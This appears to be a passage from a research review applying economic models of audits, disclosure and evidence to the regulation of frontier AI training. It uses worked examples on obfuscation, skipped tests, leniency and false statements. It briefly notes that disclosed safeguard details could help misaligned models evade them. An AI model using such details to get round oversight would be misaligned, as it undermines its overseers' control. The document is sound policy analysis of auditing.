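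Proposition 4 assumes that explainability doesn't affect audits ($\eta' = 0$), so only signalling is left and disclosure always raises both explainability and care. Under Proposition 5, disclosure lowers both when the fine is small and explainability makes audits much more effective but does little to make care cheaper.

### A numerical case

The paper's appendix uses $\Psi = p^2/(a+x)$, $C = x^2/2$ and $\gamma = m^2/2$, so $x_0$ is zero and a negative $x$ means obfuscation. Its illustrations use $K=1$ and $F=4$. If we also set $a=1$ and $\eta = 0.5 + bx$, an audit of the unaltered algorithm finds half of all misconduct, and $b$ measures how much explainability helps the auditor.

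If $b=0$, the conditions for care and audits reduce to

$$m = \frac{1}{3+x}, \qquad p = \frac{1+x}{3+x}.$$

When $x$ is private, the firm's condition is $x = 1/(3+x)^2$, which gives $x \approx 0.10$. Disclosure adds $4/(3+x)^3$, the firm's gain from being audited less, to the right-hand side, and $x$ rises to about 0.22. The table also gives solutions for two cases in which explainability helps the auditor. "Total cost" is the regulator's loss plus the firm's costs of explainability and compliance.

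| $b$ | Is $x$ disclosed? | Explainability $x$ | Care $p$ | Audit rate $m$ | Regulator's loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.10 | 36% | 32% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.22 | 38% | 31% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | No | −0.15 | 27% | 34% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | Yes | −0.08 | 30% | 34% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | No | −0.38 | 13% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | Yes | −0.65 | 4% | 23% | 0.93 | 1.15 |

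At $b=0.25$ the firm obfuscates either way, but less with disclosure, because signalling still outweighs opportunism. At $b=0.4$ opportunism outweighs signalling, so the firm makes its algorithm much more opaque to avoid audits, and care falls from 13% to 4%. With no regulation, the firm would take no care, and both the regulator's loss and the total cost would be 1. Audits with disclosure therefore leave the regulator slightly better off than no audits, but they leave society worse off, mostly because the firm spends about 0.21 on making its algorithm opaque. This is the sense in which Lambin and Raizonville suggest that leaving firms alone may be better than auditing them.

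With these numbers, the firm starts to obfuscate at $b = 0.125$ if $x$ is private and at about 0.22 if it is disclosed. Disclosure becomes harmful at about 0.27. The general formula for the private threshold is $\eta(x_0)^3KF/4$. (The appendix also prints a version with a 2 instead of the 4, apparently by mistake.) Because the formula cubes audit efficacy, weak audits make obfuscation far more likely. If audits found a quarter of misconduct instead of half, the threshold would fall from 0.125 to about 0.016. A larger fine raises the threshold, which is in tension with a remark in the paper's literature review that firms obfuscate when regulation is too stringent. Once compliance is above one half, opportunism never prevails in this version of the model, however large $b$ is.

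### Remedies for opportunism

Lambin and Raizonville propose a *minimum explainability standard* for cases where firms won't invest in explainability on their own. In the example with $b=0.4$, a rule against lowering $x$ below zero raises care to 33% and cuts the regulator's loss to 0.61, whether or not firms disclose $x$. But the regulator must define and measure explainability, which may require a demanding technical analysis of the code.

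A badly aimed standard might do harm, as weak safety rules do in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competition and bargaining between AI firms directly, does not find that weak rules backfire. Both papers study safety standards, so they are only indirect evidence about explainability standards.

Another remedy is to *bind the regulator*. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that the legislature could change the regulator's objective so that it no longer depends on $\eta(x)$. In the example, the legislature could do this by making the regulator audit as if every algorithm were as easy to inspect as the unaltered one. At $b=0.4$, this raises $x$ from −0.65 to about 0.04 and care from 4% to 35%. But at $b=1$, the firm makes its algorithm so opaque that audits find nothing, and then takes no care. The regulator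 still audits half the time, for no benefit. The minimum standard still produces 33% care at $b=1$, so it is the more robust remedy in this example if the regulator can enforce it.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also finds value in binding the auditor. It models a company that must remove people's data from a trained model on request. Thorough removal makes the model perform worse, and the auditor cannot see how thorough the company was. The auditor runs statistical tests that can miss violations and fines the company if it fails any of them. The paper proves that the auditor gets better value by committing to an inspection plan and announcing it than by keeping the plan secret. With an announced plan, the auditor inspects less and the company removes data less thoroughly, so the gain comes from lower enforcement spending. Because the auditor is the one disclosing,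 the result supports commitment by auditors but not a duty on developers to share information.

Lambin and Raizonville also think firms would have much stronger reasons to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence, though they don't include this *shifted burden of proof* in their formal analysis. If opacity counted against a firm, hiding misconduct would bring little benefit. But a careful AI developer might be unable to prove its model is safe, and would then be penalized for a fault it didn't have.

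Regulators could instead let companies choose whether to disclose. *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of a 2026 newspaper article by the economist Roland Fryer, describes two tracks. On one, a company gets lighter rules in return for full transparency to a certified auditor. On the other, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable for the harm it causes, with penalties set at the full cost to society. A dangerous company would fear the auditor and choose liability, so the choice would reveal which companies are dangerous. Hidden actions complicate the scheme, according to the same summary. A safe company might choose secrecy too if it thought the auditor might exploit its openness.

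### Simpler models or better audits?

The most accurate algorithms are often the hardest to explain, so a strict explainability standard could force firms to use less accurate ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares such a standard with audits. In its model, a lender builds a credit-scoring algorithm, and the regulator can understand only a simple summary of it, such as the weights it gives to a few facts about the borrower. The regulator can ban every algorithm too complex for the summary to describe in full, or allow any algorithm whose summary meets certain conditions.

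Let $f$ be the lender's ideal scoring rule, $f^P$ the regulator's, and $z$ the few facts that the summary covers. When the two sides want different rules for the same population, allowing complex algorithms is better for the regulator if and only if

$$\min_{\beta} E\big[(f - f^P - z'\beta)^2\big] < \min_{\beta} E\big[(f^P - z'\beta)^2\big].$$

The disagreement between the two sides must be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal rule. Blattner and colleagues expect this to be true unless the disagreement is very large or complicated. An earlier version of the paper concludes that in most settings the regulator should leave the algorithm unrestricted and audit it afterwards.

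Auditors have to ask about the right features of an algorithm. Suppose a hiring manager's algorithm scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history, and the gaps are correlated with gender. The best general summary of the algorithm may describe only how it uses degrees, which leaves the manager free to use the gaps as he likes. In a *targeted* audit, auditors examine how the algorithm uses the gaps.

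Blattner and colleagues tested this by simulating lending rules on real credit records, not by studying an actual change in regulation. The records covered about 300,000 newly opened credit cards, with 518 variables per borrower. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap to about 3.5 points and made its predictions considerably worse. An audit based on a general summary of the model cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted audit cut it almost to zero while the predictions remained good.

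Auditing only results would be cheaper, but the regulator could not tell recklessness from bad luck, such as a recession. In the 2021 version by Blattner and colleagues, such audits have another drawback, because a lender that expects punishment for any rise in defaults may turn away every risky borrower, even if its preferences match the regulator's.

*Unpacking the Black Box* rules out opportunism and obfuscation by assumption, because the regulator fixes the form of the audit in advance and the lender cannot make the summary less informative. Its result is still compatible with the case for a minimum explainability standard if the standard requires firms to keep the records an audit needs without requiring simpler models. For frontier AI, that would mean rules about logs and saved files, not limits on model size or design.

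Targeting is harder in frontier AI than in lending, where the regulator knows it is looking for racial disparities or hidden credit risk. For example, nobody would have thought to audit OpenAI's training for a reward that favoured goblins.

### Does the model fit frontier training?

Three things could plausibly play the part of explainability in frontier training:

- a readable *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers;
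- detailed logs of the training run;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

Each can help both the developer and an auditor, which must be true for the model to apply. For example, old checkpoints can help a developer find out when a bad behavior appeared and fix its cause, and they can help an auditor find out whether the developer ignored the problem.

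Some kinds of access help auditors much more than others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. It finds that training data can point to possible problems but is usually not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors often can't tell from the data how the system will behave. Keeping good records of data might therefore lead to few extra audits for a developer, and keeping checkpoints to many. This is a guess, because Lambin and Raizonville do not estimate how much any record improves audits. They also don't test their predictions on real firms.

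Their results suggest that the danger is greatest where audits start out weak, as they probably do in frontier AI. But a disclosure rule may itself strengthen audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency requirements help auditors by ensuring that companies make meaningful claims to check. In the model, that would raise $\eta$ for every firm, including opaque ones, and so give firms less reason to obfuscate.

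The model also assumes that the regulator sees $x$ exactly. In practice a regulator may see very little of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that, for systems that companies use only internally, EU regulators mainly receive high-level descriptions of the companies' safety processes. Signalling and opportunism can't have much effect if the disclosure is too vague to distinguish an inspectable model from an opaque one.

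The model has only one firm, and its revenue is fixed. With several developers and a limited audit budget, an extra audit of one means fewer for the others, so each might try to be a little harder to inspect than its rivals. Fixing revenue is less restrictive than it seems, because $C(x)$ can account for lost performance or the goodwill of customers who value transparency. But $C(x)$ covers only the cost of being explainable, not the cost of disclosing how explainable a model is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details of internal use and safeguards could reveal a company's methods to competitors, or help adversaries and misaligned models evade the safeguards.

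Lambin and Raizonville assume that auditors never find misconduct where there is none. This seems doubtful for AI, since a model's reasoning text can contain alarming passages that did not affect what it did. If more records produced more false alarms, careful developers would also have a reason to keep fewer records, and Lambin and Raizonville's model would understate the risk of obfuscation.

Finally, $p$ represents care as a single quantity, although developers divide their effort among many risks. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models this division. An audit service publishes statistics on different kinds of harm, adding random noise to protect individuals' privacy. It commits in advance to how much noise it will add to each statistic and which statistics it will follow up. The developer sees this plan and, like the teachers paid by test scores, shifts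 effort away from the harms the audit reveals least clearly. Neither this paper nor the one by Lin and colleagues models mandatory disclosure of inspectability to a regulator that cannot commit, so Lambin and Raizonville's model is still the closest of the three to this problem.

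## Will developers test and record less if they must hand over the results?

In Lambin and Raizonville's model, a firm can avoid audits by making its algorithm harder to inspect. A developer that must hand over what it knows can protect itself more simply, by learning or recording less. It can skip a test, drop an investigation early, or raise a worry in a meeting instead of writing it down.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

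Take an example with made-up numbers. A test costs the developer 1 and always finds a certain flaw if the model has it, which happens 30% of the time. Fixing the flaw costs 5 and saves the developer an expected loss of 10, for instance from lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer can keep the result to itself, its expected gain from testing is

$$0.3 \times (10 - 5) - 1 = 0.5,$$

so it runs the test. Now suppose the developer must report any flaw it finds, and the regulator then delays the release, which costs the developer another 8. The expected gain becomes

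$$0.3 \times (10 - 5 - 8) - 1 = -1.9,$$

and the developer stops testing. It breaks no rule, because it has nothing to report. The regulator learns nothing, and flaws that the developer used to fix quietly now reach the public. Any delay that costs the developer more than about 1.67 has this effect. The same arithmetic applies to records: a log that helps engineers trace faults isn't worth keeping if showing it to a regulator is likely to cost more than the log saves.

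The regulator could respond by imposing a *duty to test*. A penalty of more than 1.9 for skipping the test makes testing worthwhile again, but if the regulator detects only one skipped test in five, the penalty must exceed 9.5.

Defining what counts as a test is harder. Suppose a token test costs 0.1 and never finds anything. Running it satisfies the duty, and the developer loses only 0.1 rather than 1.9. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that governments should require disclosure if they can perfectly control what companies find out, but think regulators know too little to do that. They cite American rules that made bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design*, expect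 simple pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose what to test, and suggest that a higher standard for passing would produce better information.

A disclosure duty would probably most discourage the open-ended investigations that follow a surprise, such as OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins. A regulator can hardly list these investigations in advance, the way it can list standard tests.

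### What silence means

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied this problem in consumer markets where sellers can test their own products. They found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad results, so the seller tests to clear itself. When the law requires sellers to reveal whatever they know, customers can infer from silence only that the seller didn't test, which is less damaging.

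Polinsky and Shavell study the case in which testing costs money. In their model each firm sells a product that does an unknown amount of expected harm, $h$, and can pay to learn $h$. Let $\pi(h)$ be the firm's profit when customers expect harm $h$. Under mandatory disclosure, learning $h$ is worth

$$E[\pi(h)] - \pi(E[h])$$

to the firm. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm reveals $h$ only if it is below $\hat h$, the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. Learning $h$ is then worth

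$$\int_0^{\hat h} [\pi(h) - \pi(\hat h)]\,f(h)\,dh,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $h$. The second amount is always larger. A firm that finds bad news can keep quiet, and a firm that never looked suffers from the customers' suspicion. Suspicion doesn't force every firm to reveal its results, because some silent firms really know nothing and the ones with bad news can hide among them.

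Voluntary disclosure therefore leads firms to test more and report more good results, while mandatory disclosure ensures that customers learn of any bad results that firms find. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is. For frontier AI, learning of bad results matters most, which favours mandatory disclosure. But firms in their model cannot repair a dangerous product, whereas an AI developer often can, so private testing is worth more in AI than in their model.

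In the basic model, the choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms were. Customers then don't care how dangerous the product is, so a firm gains nothing by hiding the danger. Liability also helps in the testing example. If an undiscovered flaw cost the developer 17 instead of 10, testing would leave the developer 0.2 better off, even with the delay. But courts often cannot trace AI harms to a developer.

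A regulator could also use suspicion deliberately, by making an *adverse inference* from missing records. Suppose it treats an untested model as if it had the flaw and delays its release. The delay lowers the developer's payoff from not testing by 8, which makes testing the better choice by 6.1. Delaying about a quarter of untested models would be enough to make testing the better choice.

The regulator must commit to this, because it knows that 70% of the untested models are sound and will be reluctant to delay them. It also has to know which records should exist, so an adverse inference works best alongside a list of required records. Token tests remain a problem. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of research on health care, education and finance, report that in practice suspicion often fails to make sellers disclose. Marinovic and Varas (2016),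 in *No news is good news*, find that when companies risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, they publish less good news, probably because silence has become reassuring.

### When a regulator does better without seeing the tests

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that a regulator can gain from not seeing a company's tests, even when testing is free. In the model, the company can test a product until a deadline, and the regulator decides whether to keep the product on the market or withdraw it. Both want to keep safe products and withdraw dangerous ones, but the regulator has a higher *safety standard*, meaning it requires a higher probability of safety before keeping a product on the market. Testing may eventually prove the product safe or dangerous. Proof of safety tends to arrive sooner, so both sides grow more worried the longer the tests remain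 inconclusive.

If the regulator sees everything, a company with a much lower standard than the regulator's stops testing as soon as further inconclusive results would lead the regulator to withdraw the product. If testing is hidden, the company can disclose all its findings or none. It tests until the deadline and discloses them only if it finds proof of danger.

A simplified version with a single round of tests shows why the regulator may prefer this. Of 1,000 products, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. Tests would prove 640 of the safe products safe and 100 of the dangerous ones dangerous, and would be inconclusive for the other 260, of which 160 are safe. The regulator wants at least a 75% chance that a product is safe, while the company is content with 30%. The regulator would therefore keep an untested product, which has an 80% chance of being safe, but not one with inconclusive tests,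 which has a 62% chance.

| What the company does | Dangerous products withdrawn | Safe products withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 |
| Tests in private and reports only proof of danger | 100 | 0 |
| Tests in full view of the regulator | 200 | 160 |

The last row is best for the regulator. But a standard of $s$ means that withdrawing a dangerous product is worth $s/(1-s)$ times as much as keeping a safe one, which is 3 for the regulator and only about 0.43 for the company. For the company, losing 160 safe products outweighs removing 200 dangerous ones, so it doesn't test if the regulator will see all the results. It does test if it can keep the results private, and both sides then do better than with no tests. The regulator can reasonably keep the products it hears nothing about, since 89% of them are safe.

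The result reverses if the company's standard is closer to the regulator's. With a standard between about 44% and 62%, the company would test even if the regulator could see everything, and secrecy would only let it hide the inconclusive results. In this version, hidden testing also loses its advantage if the regulator would withdraw an untested product anyway, because testing openly then can't leave the company worse off. For AI, this means that demanding every result can discourage tests where developers may release a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous. The case for secrecy is weaker where developers must first show that a model is safe, but Herresthal finds that hidden testing can still leave both sides better off when evidence builds up gradually in either direction, because a company that tests openly may stop as soon as the results just satisfy the regulator.

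Her argument also assumes that the company cares somewhat about danger. A company that wanted to keep even its dangerous products would never report one. A regulator that could compel the tests and see all the results would get the outcome in the last row of the table, so hidden testing is a substitute for an enforceable duty to test.

*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) finds a similar effect when outsiders learn an adviser's interests instead of its findings. A seller can pay for information about a product's value and commits in advance to a rule for sharing it. The seller uses the information to steer buyers towards the products on which it earns most. When buyers are more likely to learn what the seller earns, steering is less effective and the seller gathers less precise information. If buyers always learn it, the seller gathers none. The result assumes that the chance of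 a sale rises linearly with the product's expected value. It applies only weakly to AI developers, because they also test to fix their models, whereas the seller wants information only to influence buyers.

### Leniency for self-reported flaws

Herresthal finds that the regulator often does best with partial disclosure, in which it sees the findings as often as it can without causing the company to stop testing. In the simplified version, it would look at about 37% of the results and withdraw about 137 dangerous products and 59 safe ones. She also describes work on medical trials by Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), which finds that imperfect enforcement of a disclosure duty can be best because stricter monitoring would lead some firms to stop running trials.

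A more direct remedy is to be more lenient with developers that report their own flaws. If the delay in the testing example lowered the developer's payoff by 1.5 instead of 8, testing would raise its payoff by 0.05 even without a penalty for skipping it. If leniency makes finding flaws profitable, the developer also has no reason to run a token test, as it might under a duty to test.

However, the leniency that increases testing also reduces prevention, because a developer that loses less from a flaw has less reason to train carefully. A developer that tests and reports loses 13 from a flaw with the full delay and 6.5 with the short one. A developer that doesn't test loses 10 from a flaw.

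With outside audits, the regulator could shorten the delay for self-reported flaws by much less and still get developers to test. Suppose auditors would find half of the flaws that the developer missed, and each flaw they found still brought a full delay. A missed flaw would then lower the developer's payoff by 11.5 on average, and the developer would gain from testing as long as the delay for a self-reported flaw lowered its payoff by less than about 3.17. The case for leniency here rests on this arithmetic and on the models of partial enforcement, not on evidence from AI companies.

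### Effort follows the auditors' attention

Even a developer that tests as much as before may test different things. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* analyses this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The auditor first divides its attention among several kinds of harm. For each kind $j$, a score $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1 measures how visible the harm is. It is the share of follow-up work that the auditor devotes to that harm, multiplied by how informative the published statistic is. The developer then chooses efforts $m_j$ to minimise

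$$\sum_j \eta_j\, g_j(m_j) + C(m),$$

where $g_j$ is the harm that remains and $C$ is the cost of the effort. The developer thus cares about a harm only to the extent that the auditor can see it. The auditor wants to minimise the *observability gap*,

$$\sum_j w_j\,(1-\eta_j)\, g_j(m_j),$$

in which $w_j$ is the importance of each harm to society. Remaining harm counts for more if it is hard to see.

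The paper's blind-spot theorem covers a developer who divides a fixed amount of effort between two kinds of harm. The harms start out equally large and are equally hard to reduce, but one is more visible than the other. If $w_j(1-\eta_j)$ is at least as large for the less visible harm, the developer's response leaves a larger gap than an equal split of effort would, because it moves effort to the more visible harm, where further effort does less good. Outside these conditions, the response can make the gap larger or smaller.

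The paper also works through an example with three harms of equal size, where the first matters three times as much as each of the others. The first two rows below come from the paper. The third applies its formulas to a surprise audit, where the auditor waits until the developer has finished its work, then picks one harm at random and uses all its resources on that one.

| Auditor's attention | Developer's effort on each harm | Total harm left | Total weighted by importance | Observability gap |
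|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Mostly on the first harm, announced | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.59 | 3.97 | 2.74 |
| All on one harm, drawn at random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.34 | 3.90 | 2.67 |

Announcing a focus on the important harm cuts the gap by 17% but reduces weighted harm by only about 5%. Unweighted harm rises because the developer neglects the other two harms.

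In simulations, the paper's method for choosing the auditor's plan cut the gap by 5–14% compared with spreading attention evenly when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when they did not. It did 13–20% better than a simple rule that divides attention according to importance. These results exclude the tightest privacy limit, where all the methods did about equally well. The simulated developers respond perfectly to an announced plan, and nobody has checked whether real ones do.

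The surprise audit does better in the example because the auditor sees one harm clearly while the developer has to prepare for all three, which is the argument for *unannounced targets*. Lin and colleagues found that an auditor gains by announcing its inspection plan. An auditor can do both by publishing the odds of each target being chosen and drawing the target after training ends. The surprise fails if developers can guess the target, for example because the auditors have expertise in only a few risks.

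### Meeting the visible requirement and stopping there

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, by the same two researchers (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), models a company that sells an AI system and chooses both how easy the system is to audit and how much harm to prevent. Customers require a minimum level of auditability. Penalties depend on evidence, which comes from the system's auditability and the customers' own monitoring. The company meets the minimum exactly, because going further would cost money and expose it to more penalties. It then prevents less harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*.

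In their numerical example, preventing all harm would be best. The expected harm is 0.60 if the company does nothing and 0.37 if customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch encourages customers to monitor the system, which lowers the harm to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. Audits less than half as strong would also prevent all harm, even if switching remained hard. The numbers are illustrative, and the model takes the strength of the audits as given, although audits that depend on the company's cooperation may be weak.

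Burnat and Davidson also recommend incident reporting and liability for actual harm, because neither relies on evidence that the company controls. In the testing example, liability also gives the developer a reason to test, because a developer is still liable for a harm even if it chose not to look for the cause.

Disclosure duties can still reduce harm under proxy compliance. In the model, a higher minimum always leads the company to prevent more harm, until none is left. The model's formulas imply that raising the minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eliminate the harm in the example without any independent audits. But this assumes the required records yield evidence that others can use against the company. Burnat and Davidson point out that the EU's AI Act requires extensive documentation but leaves many of the inputs, such as evaluation protocols and logs of safety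 tests, under the company's control.

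## What is a disclosure worth if nobody can check it?

A developer that holds the only records of its training can describe them however it likes. Suppose a regulator asks each developer whether it trained its model carefully and skips the audit for those that say yes. A careless developer wants to avoid the audit at least as much as a careful one does, so every developer says yes and the regulator learns nothing. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) illustrate the same problem in *Evidence Games* with the example of asking people whether they deserve a pay raise. Letting developers choose from more statements doesn't help if any developer can make any of them, because they will all choose the one that gets them the best treatment.

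Economists call a costless statement that nobody can verify *cheap talk*. In the earlier example of high- and low-stakes runs, an audit costs a careless developer 25 in expected fines and a careful one only 5, so the careless developer gains five times as much from a statement that prevents an audit. If the government believed the statement, developers would also have no reason to take care, since they could make the same claim without it and save the 10 that care costs. Cheap talk can be informative when people with different information want different things. For example, a developer that wanted the government's help with a dangerous model would have a reason to admit the danger. But most developers would rather avoid an audit whatever they have done.

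### How silence becomes informative

Disclosure works differently if developers can prove what they say. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that people with checkable evidence may voluntarily reveal nearly all of it, a result known as *unraveling*.

Suppose care in training comes in five equally common levels, from 1 (careless) to 5 (very careful). Every developer has a log that proves its level, which it can keep private but cannot forge. The regulator gives each developer an amount of freedom from audits equal to the level it expects that developer to have. If nobody shows a log, the regulator treats everyone as a 3, so developers at levels 4 and 5 do better by showing theirs. Once they do, the average level among the rest falls to 2, and developers at level 3 then have a reason to show their logs too.

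| Levels still silent | Their average level | Who gains by showing a log |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Only the careless developer stays silent, so the regulator is right to treat silence as a sign of carelessness. Developers who expect this also have a reason to take more care before training starts, as long as the extra care is worth the effort to them. They have this reason only if the log is evidence of care and not just information about risk.

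### What stops the unraveling

The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the log exists. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and Hart and colleagues give a simple version in which a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and earn 90. Those with bad evidence pretend to have none, so the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows no evidence, which is the average value of that group.

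In the five-level example, suppose that half the developers at each level had no log. Developers at levels 1 and 2 who had logs would hide them, and the regulator would treat every silent developer as about level 2.6. Even if only one developer in ten had no log, a careless developer could pass for level 1.7.

The chance to hide bad results also affects what people do before they have any results. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, imagine an agent who secretly chooses between a project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. He sometimes gets proof of the result, and his payoff is an observer's final estimate of it. If the observer expects the safe project, an agent who shows nothing gets 4, so he can do better by gambling, showing a 6 and hiding a 0. When he gets proof no more than half the time, the only equilibrium is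 for him to gamble. The observer foresees this, so the agent gets 3 on average instead of 4.

In this model, a duty to disclose all available evidence restores the better choice. So does a rival who wants to make the agent look bad and is equally likely to have evidence, but if the rival is better informed than the agent, the agent becomes too cautious. In AI, employees or outside researchers might act as the rival. This result favours mandatory disclosure, whereas the earlier models of testing often counted against it. The results differ because the agent in this model receives evidence by chance and cannot avoid it by declining to look. A duty to disclose is therefore more likely to work for records that a developer produces anyway than for tests it could skip.

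Disclosure may also be costly, for instance because a log contains trade secrets. In the five-level example, a cost of less than half a level doesn't stop the unraveling. A cost of more than one level keeps level 2 silent as well, and a cost of two levels can keep everyone silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) likewise finds that costs don't always prevent full disclosure, especially when very bad outcomes are fairly common, because observers then judge silence harshly. The model also covers Dye's case by treating missing evidence as infinitely costly to disclose.

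When only the company knows how much disclosure would cost it, outsiders can't tell whether it is staying silent to protect a secret or to hide bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. A regulator that receives training logs in confidence could lower this cost and make silence harder to excuse.

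Finally, unraveling requires a reward that rises with each level. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when the recipient has only a few possible responses, such as approving or rejecting a product. Suppose the regulator approves a model if it expects a level of at least 3.5. With full disclosure, it would approve only levels 4 and 5. But developers at levels 2 to 5 can all truthfully prove that their level is "at least 2". Their average is 3.5, so the regulator may approve them all, and a developer at level 5 gains nothing by being more precise. If the regulator values each approval by how far the level is above or below 3.5, its gains on levels 4 and 5 cancel its losses on 2 and 3, so it does no better than if it had rejected everyone.

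The same model also has an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything, because the recipient assumes the worst that a vague statement allows. A regulator should therefore ask for exact figures and, if given a range, assume the least favourable value in it.

### When hard evidence replaces commitment

So far, the value of disclosure has depended heavily on whether the regulator can commit to a rule in advance. Hart and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, commitment makes no difference once evidence is verifiable. In their example, to persuade professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to promise them at least as much as he pays professors who show nothing. But professors with bad evidence are worth less, so paying them more than the others would only make his errors larger. The best salaries he could promise are the 90 and 50 that he would choose without commitment.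 *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves a similar result for a class of problems with several agents, in which random rules don't help either.

The result requires every agent to want as high a reward as possible. Hart and colleagues give an example in which this requirement isn't met and the result fails. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have evidence that they are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence would like a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. If the dean can't commit to a pay policy, he pays everyone 45. If he can, he can pay 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, and those with bad evidence will reveal it. He has to commit because he would later want to cut the 70 to 60.

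More importantly for AI training, the professor's value is fixed before the dean sets his policy, whereas a developer can choose how much care to take in response to the regulator's policy. That is why the regulator in the example of high- and low-stakes runs needed to commit to audits even though developers disclosed the stakes truthfully. Hard evidence can remove the need for commitment when the regulator only wants to learn what has already happened, but not when it also wants to influence effort.

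Even a principal who can commit to a contract may not want to extract everything the agent knows. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), an agent secretly chooses whether to work on a project and may privately learn something about it. The principal commits to a contract and cannot charge the agent money. She is worse off because the findings are private, but her best contract can still offer the same terms to agents with different findings. Similarly, a regulator may have to pay developers more to reveal every finding than the findings are worth.

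Hart and colleagues also apply their theorem to the right to silence in criminal trials. They conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, because drawing them is part of the best policy in their model. An AI regulator would likewise do worse if it promised to ignore missing evidence. But a regulator that wants to treat silence more harshly than its own beliefs justify, as in the earlier proposal to delay untested models, still has to commit to doing so in advance.

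Contrary to the theorem, an experiment by Osun and Ozbay, also called *Evidence Games*, found that commitment affected the outcome. Some people dislike lying enough to reveal bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a recipient who can commit can set rewards that take this into account. The engineers who sign a safety report may be similarly reluctant to lie, although a company can choose who signs.

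Developers also promise in advance what they will publish. Titova and Zhang find that if the recipient only approves or rejects and there are many finely graded possibilities, the sender can do just as well without such a promise, by choosing what to reveal after it knows the facts. In the five-level example, a developer that committed to a disclosure policy could do no better than stating "at least 2".

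In these models, the sender's information is fixed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who also secretly chooses what evidence to look for, and so can break a promise by looking for something else or by hiding what it finds. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) shows that a sender who learns in secret does as well as it would with full commitment if each type of sender has a message that no lower type could send. For a careful developer, such a message would be a record that a less careful developer could not produce.

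### Penalties for false statements

If a regulator cannot check every statement, it can punish those that turn out to be false. Let $G$ be the developer's gain from a lie, $d$ the chance that someone exposes it, and $P$ the penalty. Telling the truth pays if

$$d \times P > G.$$

Suppose admitting carelessness leads to a delay costing the developer 20, while claiming to have been careful avoids the delay. If the penalty for a false claim is 100, a careless developer will admit the truth only when the chance of exposure is above 20%.

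The same penalty can also encourage care. Before training, a developer can spend 10 on care, or it can be careless and expect to lose 20 if it admits this or $100d$ if it lies. Care is the cheapest option once $d$ exceeds 10%, even though a careless developer would still lie until $d$ reaches 20%. This assumes that investigators never mistake a true claim for a false one. If they did, careful developers would also face penalties and have less reason to be careful.

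A lie is unlikely to be exposed when only the developer has the records. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the public relies "almost entirely" on what developers choose to reveal. (Its author works at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations.) Suppose investigators with access to a training log would expose a lie 25% of the time, but only 2% of the time if the developer never kept a log. The average penalty for being careless and then lying is 25 with a log but only 2 without one, much less than the cost of care. Without a log, the penalty for an exposed lie would have to rise above 500 to make care worthwhile again, and above 1,000 to make a careless developer confess.

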